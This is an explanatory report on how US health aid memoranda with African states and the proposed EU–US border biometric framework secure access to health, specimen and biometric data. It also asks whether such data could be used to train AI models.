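# Data access conditions in aid and trade deals, and their effect on AI development

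## What the deals trade and what AI models need

A data access condition is a term in a deal between governments that makes aid, trade, travel or investment benefits depend on letting the other side obtain or move data. The United States has relied heavily on such terms since late 2025. Its new health aid agreements, the first of which it signed with African states, include them. It has also asked European governments for access to biometric records, such as fingerprints and facial images, as a condition of visa-free travel, and its trade agreement with Indonesia covers the movement of data.

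The same data can be used to train AI models, which learn from examples. A health or interior ministry holds millions of examples that nobody can collect from the open internet. This raises the question of whether access gained through aid or trade lets a state, or a company working for it, build models it could not build otherwise, and whether that changes who holds power over the technology. The answer depends largely on exactly what a deal transfers, which is often unclear from the term "data sharing".

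### Conditions and the documents that carry them

The clearest example of a conditional deal is a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that can no longer pay for its imports borrows from the IMF and in return agrees to conditions such as caps on its wage bill and its borrowing from the central bank. The IMF pays out most of its loans in instalments, and its Executive Board reviews the country's progress along the way. A government that breaks one of the agreed numerical limits needs a waiver from the board.

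Economists call attaching conditions to aid "conditionality". *The Evolution of Aid Conditionality* (Guillaumont, Boussichas and Dsouza, 2023) reviews twenty years of research on it and reserves the word for aid that depends on at least one explicit condition, which excludes donors' unstated preference for friendly governments. The paper also cites Bourguignon and Gunning's point that conditions make sense only where the two sides want different things, so a government eager to share its records would not need a clause requiring it to.

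The IMF's conditions concern how the borrower runs its own economy, but under a data access condition, the recipient gives the donor something it can use. This fits a wider trend. Jan Pettersson, of the Swedish body that commissioned the review, writes in its foreword that conditions on aid serve the donor's own interests more often than they once did. Secretary of State Marco Rubio introduced the U.S. State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) by openly promising bilateral agreements that "promote our national interests while saving millions of lives".

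The deals also use data to check results. The United States intends to release later rounds of health aid only when a country meets agreed targets, and it needs data to check them. *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* (Munga and Mosero, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, describes health data as a lever for verifying results and unlocking funds. The same clause can therefore require data in exchange for aid, as a way to check results, or both, and much of the later dispute is about whether the donor may use the data for anything beyond checking results.

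Guillaumont and his co-authors found little evidence that conditions get governments to carry out economic reforms. This may not be true of data access, because reforms take years and governments can easily pretend to make them, while the other party can quickly test whether a login works.

Governments write such terms into documents of very different legal weight. In US practice, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then ratification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), treaties make up less than 7 percent of the international agreements the United States has concluded since the Second World War era. Most of the rest are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law but don't need a Senate vote. The president concludes them under a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional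 powers. A US agreement with Romania on the use of traveller information took this form.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) usually has less legal force than either. It records what two governments intend, and neither can legally enforce it against the other. The health MOUs, which are five-year memoranda on health aid between the United States and partner states, are of this kind. Paragraph 19 of Kenya's makes the lack of legal force explicit, and Maleche's *The Kenya–US Health Framework* concludes that Kenyans therefore cannot enforce it against the United States in court. Kenya's constitution still binds Kenya's own government, so a Kenyan court can halt the deal on Kenya's side, and one did within weeks.

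Courts cannot enforce a non-binding deal, but funding can still depend on compliance. According to the legal news service JURIST, which reported on a Human Rights Watch analysis of seven African deals, a country that fails to meet its data and specimen commitments, and does not fix the failure when given the chance, faces a change in its funding. This may put more pressure on a ministry that pays nurses out of that funding than a treaty would.

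The lighter form also makes the texts harder to find. Since a 2022 change in the law, the State Department has had to send Congress the text of any non-binding instrument likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, and to publish many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* lists the terms of certain foreign assistance among the exemptions from publication. The department posted five health MOUs after a freedom-of-information request, but they later disappeared from the government's website, according to the Center for Global Development's *Where the Trump Administration's Global Health Agreements Stand*.

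Most deals also include agreements beyond the MOU. A data-sharing agreement sets out which health data systems the US may access, for how long and for what purposes. A specimen-sharing agreement commits a country to send pathogen samples and related data on request. *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list kept by the US advocacy group Public Citizen, tracks the three texts separately for each country. It shows that the State Department reported Uganda's data-sharing agreement to Congress without disclosing the text.

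### Three kinds of data

A clinic reports how many malaria cases it saw in a month, the district adds up its clinics' totals, and the ministry adds up the districts'. These are aggregated data, in which no row stands for an individual. The totals come from patient records, which are record-level data with one entry per person or event, giving details such as a date, diagnosis, test result or prescription. Laboratories add their results, physical samples and the genetic sequences read from those samples. The U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) covers samples and sequencing data on new infectious diseases that could cause an epidemic. A pathogen's sequence describes only the virus or bacterium, but a blood sample also contains the patient's DNA.

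Health data sit in separate systems. The U.S. Government's *Advancing Global Health APS Addendum E Uganda*, a funding document, lists electronic medical records, laboratory information systems, a national data warehouse, and disease surveillance that runs on DHIS2, the software many health ministries use to gather clinic reports. Permission to access "the health data systems" could cover any one of these or all of them.

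Identity data, such as fingerprints, face images, iris scans and national ID numbers, tie a record to a body or a name. Fingerprints can't be replaced like passwords, so a leaked one stays compromised for life. Anyone who holds two databases containing the same ID numbers can also use them to link the records. Worldcoin, a digital identity project linked to Sam Altman of OpenAI, collected biometric data from around 300,000 Kenyans with a scanning device called the Orb. In 2025, a Kenyan court ruled that the project had broken the country's data protection law and ordered it to delete all the data it had collected there.

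Behavioural data are the logs that phones, platforms and payment systems produce as people use them, such as which mast a handset connected to, what someone searched for, and whom they paid and when. The volumes are so large because the logs are recorded automatically. Governments found these logs useful in 2020. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2025) cites reports from early in the pandemic that Kenya tracked mobile phones to enforce quarantine and that Mexican operators gave the government access to their phone antennas.

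### Five degrees of access

The weakest form of access is to published totals. Anyone can use them to chart an epidemic, compare districts or forecast next month's demand for malaria tests. They support models that make predictions for a place or a week, but not for an individual patient.

De-identified records are more detailed. The owner removes names, ID numbers and other direct identifiers, then releases the rows. Because each row links one person's circumstances to that person's outcome, a researcher can train a model to predict, for instance, which patients will stop taking their HIV drugs. But people may still be identifiable. Someone who knows a neighbour's age, village and admission date may find that only one row matches, and anyone with a second dataset that includes names can automate the matching. Munga and Mosero cite several studies in which researchers matched supposedly de-identified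 hospital and insurance records to named people.

Query access is the right to search another party's database and receive matching entries without receiving a copy of the database. For example, a border officer can submit a fingerprint and learn whether the other country has a file on that person. The host keeps the database and can log, cap or refuse searches. Query access is therefore useful for finding a particular person but poorly suited to training a model, which needs a great many examples at once. With an unlimited right to search, however, a party could eventually copy the database through repeated queries.

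A login to a live system is an account on the software the ministry uses, so the receiver sees new entries as clinics make them. Depending on its permissions, an account may show only monthly counts, which reveal less than a file of de-identified records would, or it may let the receiver open and export patient files, which reveal nearly everything. Kenya's deal provides for aggregate data from dashboards and reporting tools, with a jointly agreed list of systems, authorised users and access levels, according to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that in Uganda the United States gets direct, real-time access to nine systems for seven years, including the one that manages individuals' medical records, even though the same agreement provides only for aggregated data without personal identifiers.

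Bulk transfer gives the receiver a copy of a whole dataset. The receiver can train any number of models on the data, join it to other datasets and keep using it after relations with the owner worsen. The owner cannot see any of this. Under its deal, Kenya remains the sole owner of its data, but Maleche and his co-authors doubt that ownership means much if Kenya cannot prevent misuse or ensure deletion.

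The length of access matters less for AI than one might expect, because a model trained on a set of records keeps what it learned from them even if the developer later loses access or deletes the file.

### How developers train a model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training means showing the model examples and adjusting the weights each time it gets one wrong. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind well-known chatbots. A specialised model does one job, like predicting disease or recognising faces.

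Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage in developing a frontier model. Developers feed the model text, images and sound, much of it from the internet, until it has broadly learned how such material fits together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. By comparison, a health ministry with records of ten clinic visits for each of fifty million people would hold half a billion entries, most of them a few words and numbers long.

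Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A developer might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images so that it reads scans better. This stage needs much less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labour, partly because people have to label the examples. It can also work with very little data. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model. A few thousand well-labelled patient records could therefore matter for fine-tuning, though they would not for pretraining.

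Evaluation means testing a model, ideally on cases that were not in its training data. Developers often fail to do this because questions from well-known tests leak into the training data, which inflates the model's scores. Even uncontaminated tests are poor predictors of performance in real use. A company that wants to know whether its tuberculosis model works in Kampala needs records of Kampala patients with known outcomes that were not used in training, and government systems hold those records. Of the three stages, evaluation may be where a modest amount of restricted data helps most.

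Building and running AI models takes three inputs: compute (the chips and machine time used to train and run models), data, and skilled staff. Together, these cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading general-purpose system built from scratch. A data access condition supplies only the data. How much that helps a country with little compute and few skilled staff, or one with plenty of both, is a separate question from how sensitive the data are.

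### From USAID's closure to Kenya's signature

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran much of America's civilian foreign aid for decades. On 28 March 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that it meant to dissolve the agency, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review*. On 1 July USAID stopped implementing foreign assistance, and the State Department took over what remained. People commonly call this the agency's closure, though FedManager's *USAID Cut to Almost Nothing as State Department Takes Over Aid Distribution* noted at the time that only Congress can formally abolish it.

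The State Department released the America First Global Health Strategy on 18 September 2025. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) reports that under the strategy, the United States would sign agreements directly with governments, reduce its own contribution over the period and have partner states pay more. It would also step back from managing individual clinics. That is probably part of why it wants data from partner states, since it would have to get its figures from the ministries that run the clinics.

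Kenya signed the first agreement on 4 December 2025, and Rwanda signed the next day. Rubio and Musalia Mudavadi, Kenya's Prime Cabinet Secretary, signed a framework worth $2.5 billion over five years, of which the United States plans to provide up to $1.6 billion, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States and Kenya sign five-year, $2.5 billion health cooperation framework* (2025). By mid-2026 the State Department had concluded more than 30 such agreements.

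## How US health aid agreements secure access to data

The health MOUs all start from one template, and each leads to companion agreements that contain most of the data terms. By Public Citizen's count, 36 countries had signed an MOU by October 2026, most recently Zambia, which had rejected an earlier version. The main texts of 20 are public, and drafts of two others, South Sudan's and Zambia's, have leaked. Fewer companion agreements are available, with Public Citizen's list linking to nine specimen-sharing agreements and only one signed data-sharing agreement, Kenya's.

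The State Department told ProPublica that it would release the agreements once it finished negotiating with every partner government, and it gave September 2027 as the date for answering the newsroom's records request. Most of what outsiders know about the data terms therefore comes from the template, a few signed texts, and reporters who have seen unpublished documents.

Human Rights Watch reviewed seven of the MOUs and put the US contribution over five years at between $124 million, for Liberia, and $1.8 billion, for Nigeria. Those two deals plus Kenya's and Uganda's come to about $5.3 billion. The total for all 36 can't be calculated from the texts because sixteen are missing.

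### The strategy and the template

The America First Global Health Strategy, which does not bind foreign governments, sets out what the U.S. State Department wanted from the new deals, including earlier warning of outbreaks and help to "promote and export American health innovation". According to ProPublica, five large drug companies and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were among the sponsors of the launch event. The lead negotiator was Brad Smith, an entrepreneur whose earlier companies relied partly on data to cut healthcare costs.

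Smith's team worked from a template, the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Understanding*, with blanks for each country's details. In it, the partner government names the software it uses for medical records, laboratory results, pharmacies, outbreak alerts and medical stock, along with its national data warehouse, which collects data from these systems. It promises to use penalties or rewards so that health workers enter 90 percent of patient visits into electronic records within two years of a facility getting the software. It also agrees to sign data-sharing and specimen-sharing agreements, each with a suggested length of 25 years, although the aid stops at the end of 2030. When the document surfaced in November 2025, a senior State Department official said the US was committed to transparency and accountability but did not elaborate, according to The Star's *US seeks pathogen data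 in exchange for foreign health aid, document shows* (2025).

Two clauses in the template link aid to data. Under section 4.6, a country that fails to provide data for audits risks changes to its planned aid or the end of the MOU. Section 4.7 attaches the same risk to the two companion agreements.

The audit clauses give the US a second way to obtain the data. The template commits the country to provide "any data access, on-site access, or other information" needed to check its reported health figures at up to 5 percent of facilities. Other audit clauses cover the supply chain, the country's own spending, and compliance with US law, particularly the Helms Amendment, which bars the use of US aid for abortion as a method of family planning. Human Rights Watch found that Mozambique, Rwanda and Liberia promised to provide any data the US requests to check this compliance, with no explicit privacy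 safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for this access, because an auditor can check a monthly total only by comparing it with the clinic's registers, which means reading individual patients' records. So even if the data-sharing agreement limits the US to aggregated data, US officials may be able to see more than that.

### What the signed MOUs changed

Governments negotiated many of these terms down. The U.S. Government's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with Uganda limits the data-sharing agreement to seven years, which covers the five years of the MOU and two more for reporting. It limits the specimen-sharing agreement to five years unless the two sides extend it. Uganda owns the data, and all data activities are to comply with its Data Protection and Privacy Act.

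Uganda also secured softer penalties for failing to provide data. A joint committee looks for the cause and agrees on a plan to fix it, and funding cuts are "a measure of last resort". The MOU is much harsher about health spending. If Uganda falls short of its promised increase, the United States plans to cut its own contribution by two dollars for every dollar missing. Uganda conceded a good deal on audits, accepting three working days' notice, and no notice for spot checks at up to 5 percent of facilities.

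The U.S. Government's *Cooperation Framework* (2025) with Kenya gives Kenya more control over audits and data sharing. Both governments choose the facilities to audit, and any information Kenya hands over is subject to Kenyan law and its data protection commissioner's agreement.

Elsewhere the negotiated terms vary with little apparent logic. Public Citizen's *“America First” Global Health Agreements* compares nine signed MOUs with the template. Most countries kept the threat to end the deal over data and specimens, but Lesotho removed it. Every country whose terms are known shortened the specimen-sharing agreement, and most shortened the data-sharing agreement, to five, seven or ten years. Rwanda kept a 25-year term for data sharing, according to Human Rights Watch.

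The companion agreements can therefore outlast the aid, which weakens the threat of cutting aid to enforce them. Uganda's breach clause applies only while the United States is funding activities under the MOU. Planned US funding for Kenya falls from $414 million in 2026 to $161 million in 2030. A ministry that stops sharing data in 2031 would lose nothing under these clauses, though it might lose its chance of a new deal.

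The aid also increases the amount of data available. The United States plans to spend $113 million on Uganda's health data systems, while Uganda intends to have electronic medical records working in all facilities down to mid-level health centres by 2028. The two governments also want the share of data fields found accurate in an annual audit to rise from 69 percent to 95 percent by 2030. In Kenya, the United States intends to provide $175 million, and the Kenyan government plans to extend its hospital software, TaifaCare, from 1,500 public facilities to 8,000 public and faith-based ones by 2028. These are sensible goals for a health ministry, but meeting them would also mean that the systems hold far more patient records, and more reliable ones, in the last year of access than at signing.

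### Data-sharing agreements in Uganda, Kenya and Liberia

The journalist Emily Bass published the model data-sharing agreement in *US Demands Log-In Credentials for Other Countries' Health Data Systems* while governments were still negotiating. The agreement lists seven types of system, including electronic medical records. It can cover any of these systems that supports health programmes and has had US financial, technical or other assistance. After two decades of American health aid, many systems probably meet those conditions. The United States gets login credentials for 25 years, and if the country ends the deal, access continues for another ten years. The model agreement refers only to US law.

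Uganda's signed agreement is much narrower than this, though still broad. According to ProPublica, which reviewed the unpublished text, it opens nine systems for seven years. They include medical records, the central repository for all of the country's health information, laboratory data and the data that community health workers collect. Uganda must provide logins "or other secure access mechanisms" to the US government and its contractors to use in delivering and auditing healthcare.

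The rule that Uganda shares only aggregated data has an exception for "sensitive personal data", with three conditions:

- the people concerned have consented;
- there is a compelling public health emergency of international concern;
- there is no other way to provide the information in a "timely and accurate format".

ProPublica describes these conditions as applying together. Read literally, that makes the exception very narrow, because a ministry can hardly ask thousands of patients for permission during an Ebola outbreak. The exception would be much wider if officials counted the general forms patients sign at clinics as consent.

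The logins create a larger uncertainty. The aggregation rule limits what Uganda hands over, but a person with a login to a medical records system can get data directly, so what they can see depends more on the account's permissions than on the rule. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer who specialises in digital rights, asked ProPublica whether the systems can produce anonymised data to the required standard. If someone gains unauthorised access, the United States must notify Uganda promptly, and the two governments must assess the breach together and agree on a remedy.

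In Kenya, the jointly agreed list of systems and users gives the government a say over each login. But the two sides had only pledged to draw up the list, according to African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026), so the agreement's scope was still undecided when Kenya signed it. The agreement lasts seven years from signature, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7 year data sharing agreement*, so access runs to December 2032. Maleche pointed out that the funding ends two years earlier and asked who would maintain the systems after that.

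Kenya's commitment on personal data is weaker than Uganda's in one respect. Kenya agrees to withhold individual-level or identifiable information only "to the maximum extent practical", which leaves officials to decide what is practical. In other respects the Kenyan text is stronger. Maleche and colleagues list a ban on using data beyond the agreed purposes, a duty to report breaches that involve identifiable information, and a clause under which Kenyan law prevails if the two sides disagree. They doubt that Kenya could detect a violation, because the permitted activities include surveillance, analytics, reporting and emergency response, and almost any use of the data could be described as one of these.

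Liberia has the weakest protection of the three. Its MOU requires "interlinked and interoperable" data systems covering surveillance, laboratories, health, the environment and agriculture, according to ProPublica. Abdoul Jalil Djiberou Mahamadou, a bioethics researcher, told ProPublica that the MOU lacks a clause, standard in US contracts, that would limit the United States to the minimum data it needs. Liberia also has no national data privacy law, and neither government has released the data-sharing agreement.

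### What the aid comes to per person

Under its MOU with Uganda, the United States plans to provide $1,719,960,000 over five years. The MOU lists Uganda's population as 45.9 million, so the aid comes to $37.47 per resident, or an average of $7.49 a year. The yearly amount falls from $8.95 per resident in 2026 to $5.57 in 2030. Averaged over the seven years of data access, the aid is $5.35 per resident a year.

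The yearly sums in Kenya's framework total $1.63 billion, or roughly $6 per resident per year, assuming a population of about 55 million. Liberia's $124 million comes to roughly $4.50 per resident per year, assuming about 5.5 million people.

| | Uganda | Kenya | Liberia |
|---|---|---|---|
| US funding over five years | $1.72 billion | $1.63 billion | $124 million |
| Per resident per year | $7.49 | about $6 | about $4.50 |
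| Length of data access | 7 years | 7 years | unpublished |
| Individual-level data | only with consent, in an emergency, if there is no other way | withheld "to the maximum extent practical" | terms unpublished |
| Governing law | laws of both countries | Kenyan law prevails in a disagreement | no national data privacy law |

The money pays for drugs, tests and salaries, so these figures don't show the price of a medical record. The United States used to give more of this money without asking for direct benefits in return. Vincent Lin of Partners in Health, a charity that provides healthcare in poor countries, calculated for ProPublica that in 2030 Uganda will receive 45 percent less American global health funding than when Trump returned to office. By agreeing to the data terms, Uganda got a smaller cut than it would have if it had refused.

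### Pathogen samples and the products made from them

The United States has left the World Health Organization (WHO) and lost access to the network through which it learned about new outbreaks. The specimen-sharing agreements partly replace that access. While the MOUs consist of plans and intentions, the U.S. Government's model specimen-sharing agreement reads like a binding agreement, because it uses the word "shall", enters into force 30 days after signature and has no clause denying its legal effect.

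When the United States asks for samples of a new pathogen with epidemic potential, the partner country must begin sending them, along with related data, within five days. The template MOU sets a stricter deadline of five days from the pathogen's detection. The related data can include the sample's collection site and the patient's age and sex, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026).

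The country also consents in advance to the US government passing the samples and data to up to ten American organisations outside government. Each must be able to help develop diagnostics or medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs. The model agreement doesn't name the organisations or require the United States to tell the country who they are.

In return, if someone develops a product "primarily" from the country's samples, the United States will prioritise the country's requests for it immediately after American domestic need, and will make best efforts to offer a price no higher than the US government pays. Both commitments depend on available funds. The word "primarily" could also exclude many products, since developers often combine material from several strains in one vaccine, and the United States could argue that no single country was the main source.

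The specimen agreement has a 25-year term, but either side can end it with a year's notice once the MOU is no longer in effect. While the MOU is in effect, the model agreement gives the partner country no way to leave only the specimen agreement. Even after a country leaves, the United States may keep using whatever it has already received.

Of the six specimen agreements ProPublica reviewed, only Nigeria's commits the United States to facilitate "priority access" to the resulting products and to donate some of them. Under the same agreement, the US government will credit Nigerian institutions in publications and intends to share findings relevant to public health. Nigeria's MOU also requires a data and specimen governance committee to approve sharing case by case, according to Human Rights Watch.

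Uganda secured a promise of access "proportional to country needs". Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique persuaded the United States to notify them when it passes on a sample. But their agreements drop the limit of ten recipients, so these governments will know who has their samples but have no guarantee that the number will stay small. The other four agreements that Public Citizen examined kept the template's wording on benefits.

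State Department disclosures show that at least eleven countries have signed specimen agreements. Kenya signed an MOU but not a specimen agreement. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya said it would share data on request if its regulators approved and the data related to work the United States supports.

### Whether the texts allow AI training

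None of the published texts described here lists training AI models as a purpose of data access, and none forbids it. The template MOU, Uganda's MOU and the model specimen agreement contain no provision on AI. Whether a developer could train on the data therefore depends on general clauses about purpose.

The main limit on how the data can be used is a confidentiality clause, which appears in the template and both signed MOUs. Each government is expected to get written consent before passing on information it receives or using it for purposes other than those for which it was provided. For Uganda, those purposes are tracking the MOU's long-term performance and accounting to Congress for the money. On an ordinary reading, this rules out selling the data or using it to train an unrelated commercial product. The clause makes exceptions for uses that the law requires and for sharing the information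 with each government's contractors. The contractor exception may matter a good deal, because ProPublica reports that the Trump administration plans to involve private companies in managing and processing the data to an unprecedented extent. A contractor that trained its own product on the data would breach the purpose limit, but the MOU is non-binding and gives the partner government no way to inspect what the contractor did.

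Kenya's framework is the only signed text that discusses AI, and it concerns AI in Kenya's own health system. The two governments intend to support machine learning that helps clinicians make decisions, AI for disease surveillance and forecasting medical supplies, and a "data lake", a large store of raw data for advanced analysis. Kenya's data-sharing agreement lets the United States use the data only for purposes consistent with the framework's metrics or activities, and those activities include these projects. An American contractor building a decision-support tool for TaifaCare could therefore plausibly train it on Kenyan data without breaking the purpose limit.

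What happens to the tool afterwards is less clear. Under the framework, the two governments settle rights to intellectual property in jointly developed products case by case, and each needs the other's written consent to use or license that intellectual property. Kenya could therefore object to the company selling the model elsewhere if the two governments had developed it jointly, but the clause would not cover a model the company had developed alone. Uganda's MOU has no equivalent clause.

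The specimen agreements are more permissive, since their stated purpose is to develop products. Training an AI model on viral sequences to design vaccines would fit the purpose of the template agreement. A country may also post its sequences on a public database at the request of the United States, and any developer can use them there. The text doesn't mention AI models trained on the sequences, so the promise of access to countermeasures might not extend to a product later designed with such a model for a different disease.

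The evidence that the United States negotiated the health agreements in order to train AI models is circumstantial. It consists mainly of the US strategy's commercial language, the planned role for private companies, and access to data that is broad compared with what the programmes need. The documents ProPublica cites give other purposes. ProPublica reported that a nation's health data could be extremely valuable to companies training AI models, and Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment told the newsroom that Africans would have no way of knowing how companies use the data. Munga's statement fairly describes the texts of the agreements, but neither statement is evidence of why the United States negotiated them.

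Some of the criticism in Kenya also seems to concern the template more than the deal Kenya signed. The Standard's *Suspect health deal* reports objections that the agreement puts US federal law above Kenya's constitution and could last up to 25 years. Semafor's *Kenya pushes back as US eyes more African health deals* also describes sharing for up to 25 years. Both points fit the model agreement that Bass published, but Kenya's signed text lasts seven years and gives priority to Kenyan law. The Standard's article also argues that the deal keeps Kenya a supplier of data and holds back its own AI industry, an objection the shorter term doesn't answer.

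### The State Department's defence and the PEPFAR precedent

The State Department denies that the deals involve anything new. Spokesperson Tommy Pigott told ProPublica that they cover "only the same kinds of aggregated, de-identified data" that governments have shared for years to fight HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and that the United States receives no personally identifiable information. Deputy spokesperson Mignon Houston made a similar point about Kenya, saying that the data belong to the Kenyan government under its own privacy laws, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Says Only Epidemiological Data Will Be Shared Amid Privacy Fears* (2025).

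Much of this fits the documents. The Ugandan and Kenyan agreements both make aggregated data the rule, and the targets in the MOUs, such as the number of people on HIV treatment or the share of infants vaccinated against polio, are counts and percentages. But Pigott's phrase conflates aggregated data with de-identified records, and only de-identified records could train a model to make predictions about a patient. For AI, whether the United States receives totals or individual records matters more than whether names are attached.

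The precedent Pigott had in mind is mainly PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which has led American work on HIV abroad since 2003. PEPFAR built its own systems for anonymised data, separate from government health records, and paid for large household surveys, some of which collected samples, to measure how far HIV had spread. The United States therefore held detailed health data from African countries long before 2025, and Pigott is right that sharing anonymised data is an old practice.

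PEPFAR's databases held the data its own programmes collected. Trump administration officials and others criticised this arrangement as inefficient because it left countries with two sets of records, and the new MOUs merge the American systems into national ones. Under Kenya's framework, for example, the systems the US government operates are to move to Kenya's Digital Health Agency. This gives Kenya control over data that Americans used to manage. It also means that US officials checking on HIV treatment look for the figures in national systems that also cover other illnesses.

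Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, summed up the new approach as "just give me the login to your data systems" and said that the United States would never accept such terms itself. She also doubted that six months was enough time to merge systems built separately over more than twenty years. Bass accepts that donors may ask for routine reports on the agreed targets and for a way to verify them, but objects that the model agreement requires access to seven types of system to track a short list of basic figures.

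## Biometric records as the price of visa-free travel

The health agreements offer poorer countries aid in return for data. The United States is making a similar demand of mostly wealthy countries in return for visa-free travel. Its Visa Waiver Program lets citizens of 43 countries visit for up to 90 days without a visa, according to *Forced border partnership* (2026). In February 2022 the Biden administration announced that every member, and every country hoping to join, would have to sign an Enhanced Border Security Partnership (EBSP) with the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The partnership would give DHS access to the other country's biometric records for immigration screening, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2025), which represents EU governments. The Trump administration has kept the requirement.

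DHS expects working partnerships by 31 December 2026 and will then assess whether each country has complied. Biometric Update's *EU extends data deals with UK, starts negotiating with US* reports that a country that refuses may lose its place in the program from 2027. Its citizens would then need visas. All EU states except Bulgaria, Cyprus and Romania are in the program. Because DHS plans an assessment rather than automatic expulsion, it could probably give more time to a country that is close to signing.

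The United States has added conditions for visa-free travel before. It required biometric passports from 2006 and online pre-registration, known as ESTA, from 2008. It then required agreements that let police compare fingerprints and DNA with a partner's files during criminal investigations. An EBSP query needs no criminal investigation, and it can concern people who gain nothing from the deal, such as a Moroccan citizen living in Spain, who would need a US visa anyway. Lund and Berthélémy (2026), in an analysis for the campaign group European Digital Rights, object that such people's data are used to bargain for EU citizens' visa-free travel.

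### One query, step by step

The most detailed public terms are in the Council of the EU's *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2026), a draft from April that the British civil liberties group Statewatch obtained and published. The framework sets common rules, and each member state then signs its own agreement with the United States listing the databases that American officials may search.

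Suppose a Portuguese man applies online for permission to fly to Boston, or reaches the passport desk there. Under the April draft, the exchange would run as follows:

1. American officials search their own databases. They may also query Portugal if they have "reason to believe" that the man's entry could pose a genuine risk to public security or public order. He must have some link with Portugal, such as citizenship or a past stay.
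2. They send his name, date of birth or national ID number, his fingerprints, or both, with a reference number and a code for the type of encounter.
3. The Portuguese system searches the agreed databases and replies in near real time.
4. If it finds no match, Portugal sends no personal data. The United States still learns that the man is not in those databases.
5. If it finds a match, Portugal confirms it and sends any photographs it has, along with details such as his full name and date of birth.
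6. If the bilateral agreement provides for it, Portugal also assesses at once whether the match points to a risk, such as a conviction, a terrorist threat or an immigration violation, and sends the result.
7. The United States may ask for more. A Portuguese official must check the request against the agreed conditions before sending anything else.

Portuguese border guards could query American databases in the same way.

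Only the last step explicitly requires a human on the Portuguese side. Lund and Berthélémy argue that the deadline makes the risk assessment automatic in practice too. Their argument is convincing for queries from the border, which need an answer in near real time, and less so for visa applications, where the answer must come "without delay". They compare the draft with Prüm, the system through which EU police forces search each other's databases. In Prüm the automatic reply only confirms a match, and a country can refuse the follow-up request for details. American border officials would therefore get more from an automatic search than EU police get from one another.

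The "reason to believe" test is also looser than it sounds, because it can rest on patterns, risk scenarios or the fact that American systems already contain information about the person. Read literally, that last ground could cover anyone who has visited the United States. The bilateral agreements would cap the number of people screened, and Lund and Berthélémy regard this cap as the only hard limit on the searches.

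### What the drafts cover and what each side may keep

DHS has indicated that after a match it may seek biographical details, travel document information, convictions and arrests for serious crimes, and immigration status, according to Biometric Update's *EU divisions persist over US border biometric data framework*. The US defines a serious crime as any offence with a maximum sentence of a year or more.

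The April draft also has an article on sensitive data, including ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership, genetic data, health and sexual life. The article only requires "appropriate safeguards" when either side processes such data, and the bilateral agreements determine which categories a country hands over. Some coverage wrongly treats the article as an American claim on all of this data. The safeguards are weak because the draft only lists measures that the two sides may use, such as special training for staff.

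The draft sets no maximum time for keeping the data. Each side follows its own law, which must prevent it from keeping records for longer than is "necessary and appropriate". Lund and Berthélémy report that DHS keeps biometric and biographic records for up to 75 years. The notice for the Automated Targeting System, which DHS uses to profile all travellers, sets a limit of 15 years, but DHS also processes the data in other systems. If the agreement ends, the United States may keep using the data it has received, under the agreement's rules.

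The European side may also keep records of the queries it receives. Portugal learns from a query that American officials have doubts about a particular person. It may ask for more information about that person, but only to check and audit its own files.

DHS is replacing its main biometric database, IDENT, with a system called HART. According to Statewatch (2022), which obtained a DHS brochure for potential partners, IDENT held over 270 million identities from more than 40 US agencies in 2022. It also held over 1.1 billion "encounters", the occasions on which an agency collected someone's biometrics, or about four per person. In the brochure, DHS offered partners up to millions of searches a year, with no officer involved in the reply. European queries that use fingerprints would also send DHS new biometric data, and US law would govern how long the department keeps it.

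### From the mandate to the Commission's text

EU governments agreed in June 2024 that they wanted a common framework, and the European Commission proposed a negotiating mandate in July 2025. The Council adopted one on 16 December 2025. It never published the final directives, but its note sets out the main principles. The United States would have access only to national databases, queries would require specific triggers, there would be no mass transfer of data, and the text would comply with EU law, including the AI Act. The Council also asked member states not to negotiate bilaterally in the meantime, because separate talks would weaken the EU's position. But some member states already had partnerships with the United States, which the draft requires the United States to bring into line with it.

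Talks began in January 2026, and by April the lead negotiators had an agreement in principle. Several governments were unhappy with it, and in July some still had "substantial concerns" about later uses of the data, retention periods and sensitive information, according to a Council document that the news outlet Euractiv reviewed.

The Commission put forward a revised text on 10 September and proposed that the Council sign it. Cuomo (2026) reports in *EU–US* that only a "serious and genuine" risk can now justify a query, where the April draft required only a genuine one, and that the two sides must now review the retention period at least once a year. The review makes the period easier to shorten but doesn't cap it.

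The Council must approve the signing, and the European Parliament must consent before the agreement can be concluded. Both approvals were outstanding on 28 September, when the Parliament published *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026), a briefing for its members. The April draft allows the two sides to apply the framework provisionally from the day they sign it, which could save months. Each country would still need a bilateral agreement, in some cases with its own parliament's approval, and a technical connection to DHS. That made the December deadline look unrealistic for much of the EU. The Council had anticipated this a year earlier, when it drafted a reply for member states to send to Washington asking for flexibility on the date.

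The framework would not cover the whole EU. Denmark is outside it and would need its own agreement with the United States, and Ireland would have to opt in.

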